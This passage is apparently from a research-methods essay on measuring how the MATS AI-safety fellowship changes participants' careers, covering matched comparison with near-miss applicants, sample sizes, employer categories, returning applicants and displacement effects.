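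A pure cut-off design would not work well, because mentors use their own judgement and may want different things. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, warn that the method does not suit many science funding schemes. Researchers could instead match applicants on both the mentors' rankings and MATS's central score, which would control for most of what the selectors knew. For MATS's experimental track in summer 2026, research skills made up half of that score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent.

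One cohort would be too small to detect the difference in either example. In the pessimistic example, where 30 per cent of fellows and 45 per cent of near misses are in the independent field, a study would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. In the optimistic example, where the shares are 30 per cent of fellows and 20 per cent of near misses, it would need about 290 in each group. At 63 near misses a round, MATS would need three rounds for the pessimistic example and five for the optimistic one, and more if it kept only the closest matches. Constellation could help enlarge the sample with applicants to Astra and to Anthropic's safety track.

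The researchers would have to define the employer categories before they looked at the results, and put each person in exactly one category on each date. A workable list would be:

- safety work at a frontier lab
- other work at a frontier lab
- a safety nonprofit or company
- a university
- a government body
- independent research on a grant
- work or study outside AI safety
- no job

Evaluators would record where each applicant worked before applying, then again one, two and three years after the admission decision. Whoever categorises these workplaces should not know which applicants were accepted. People at universities would need to be classified by research topic, because a doctoral student in AI safety belongs to the independent field and one in computer graphics does not.

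Most of this information is on public job profiles, so the study would not depend on who answers a survey. Miserocchi and colleagues matched more than 20,000 ICLR authors to such profiles. They found that accepted authors were no more likely than rejected ones to report a full-time job; such a difference would have biased the results. The Dutch researchers, by contrast, could not identify 12 per cent of unfunded applicants in the publication records, compared with under 5 per cent of funded ones. A fellowship could match applicants more easily because it has their CVs, but it should ask for permission to use applications in this way.

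Rejected applicants often try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. A study of the fellowship's effect should keep rejected applicants in the rejected group even if they later get in. Moving them would leave only those who gave up or failed again in that group, which would make the fellowship look better than it is. Keeping them there means the study measures the effect of getting in on one occasion, which is smaller than the effect of the programme existing at all.

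When a nonprofit has hired a fellow, the researchers could allow for displacement by asking who it would have hired otherwise. If the answer is usually someone just as good, the programme has changed who does independent research more than how many people do it. If the post would have stayed empty, the field has probably gained a researcher.

The study would mainly show what happens to people near the cut-off, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for 140 places instead of 120. The study would show less about the strongest fellows, who might have succeeded anyway, and almost nothing about rare founders such as Marius Hobbhahn. A programme could report those cases separately, along with how many people each new organisation employs and where those people worked before.
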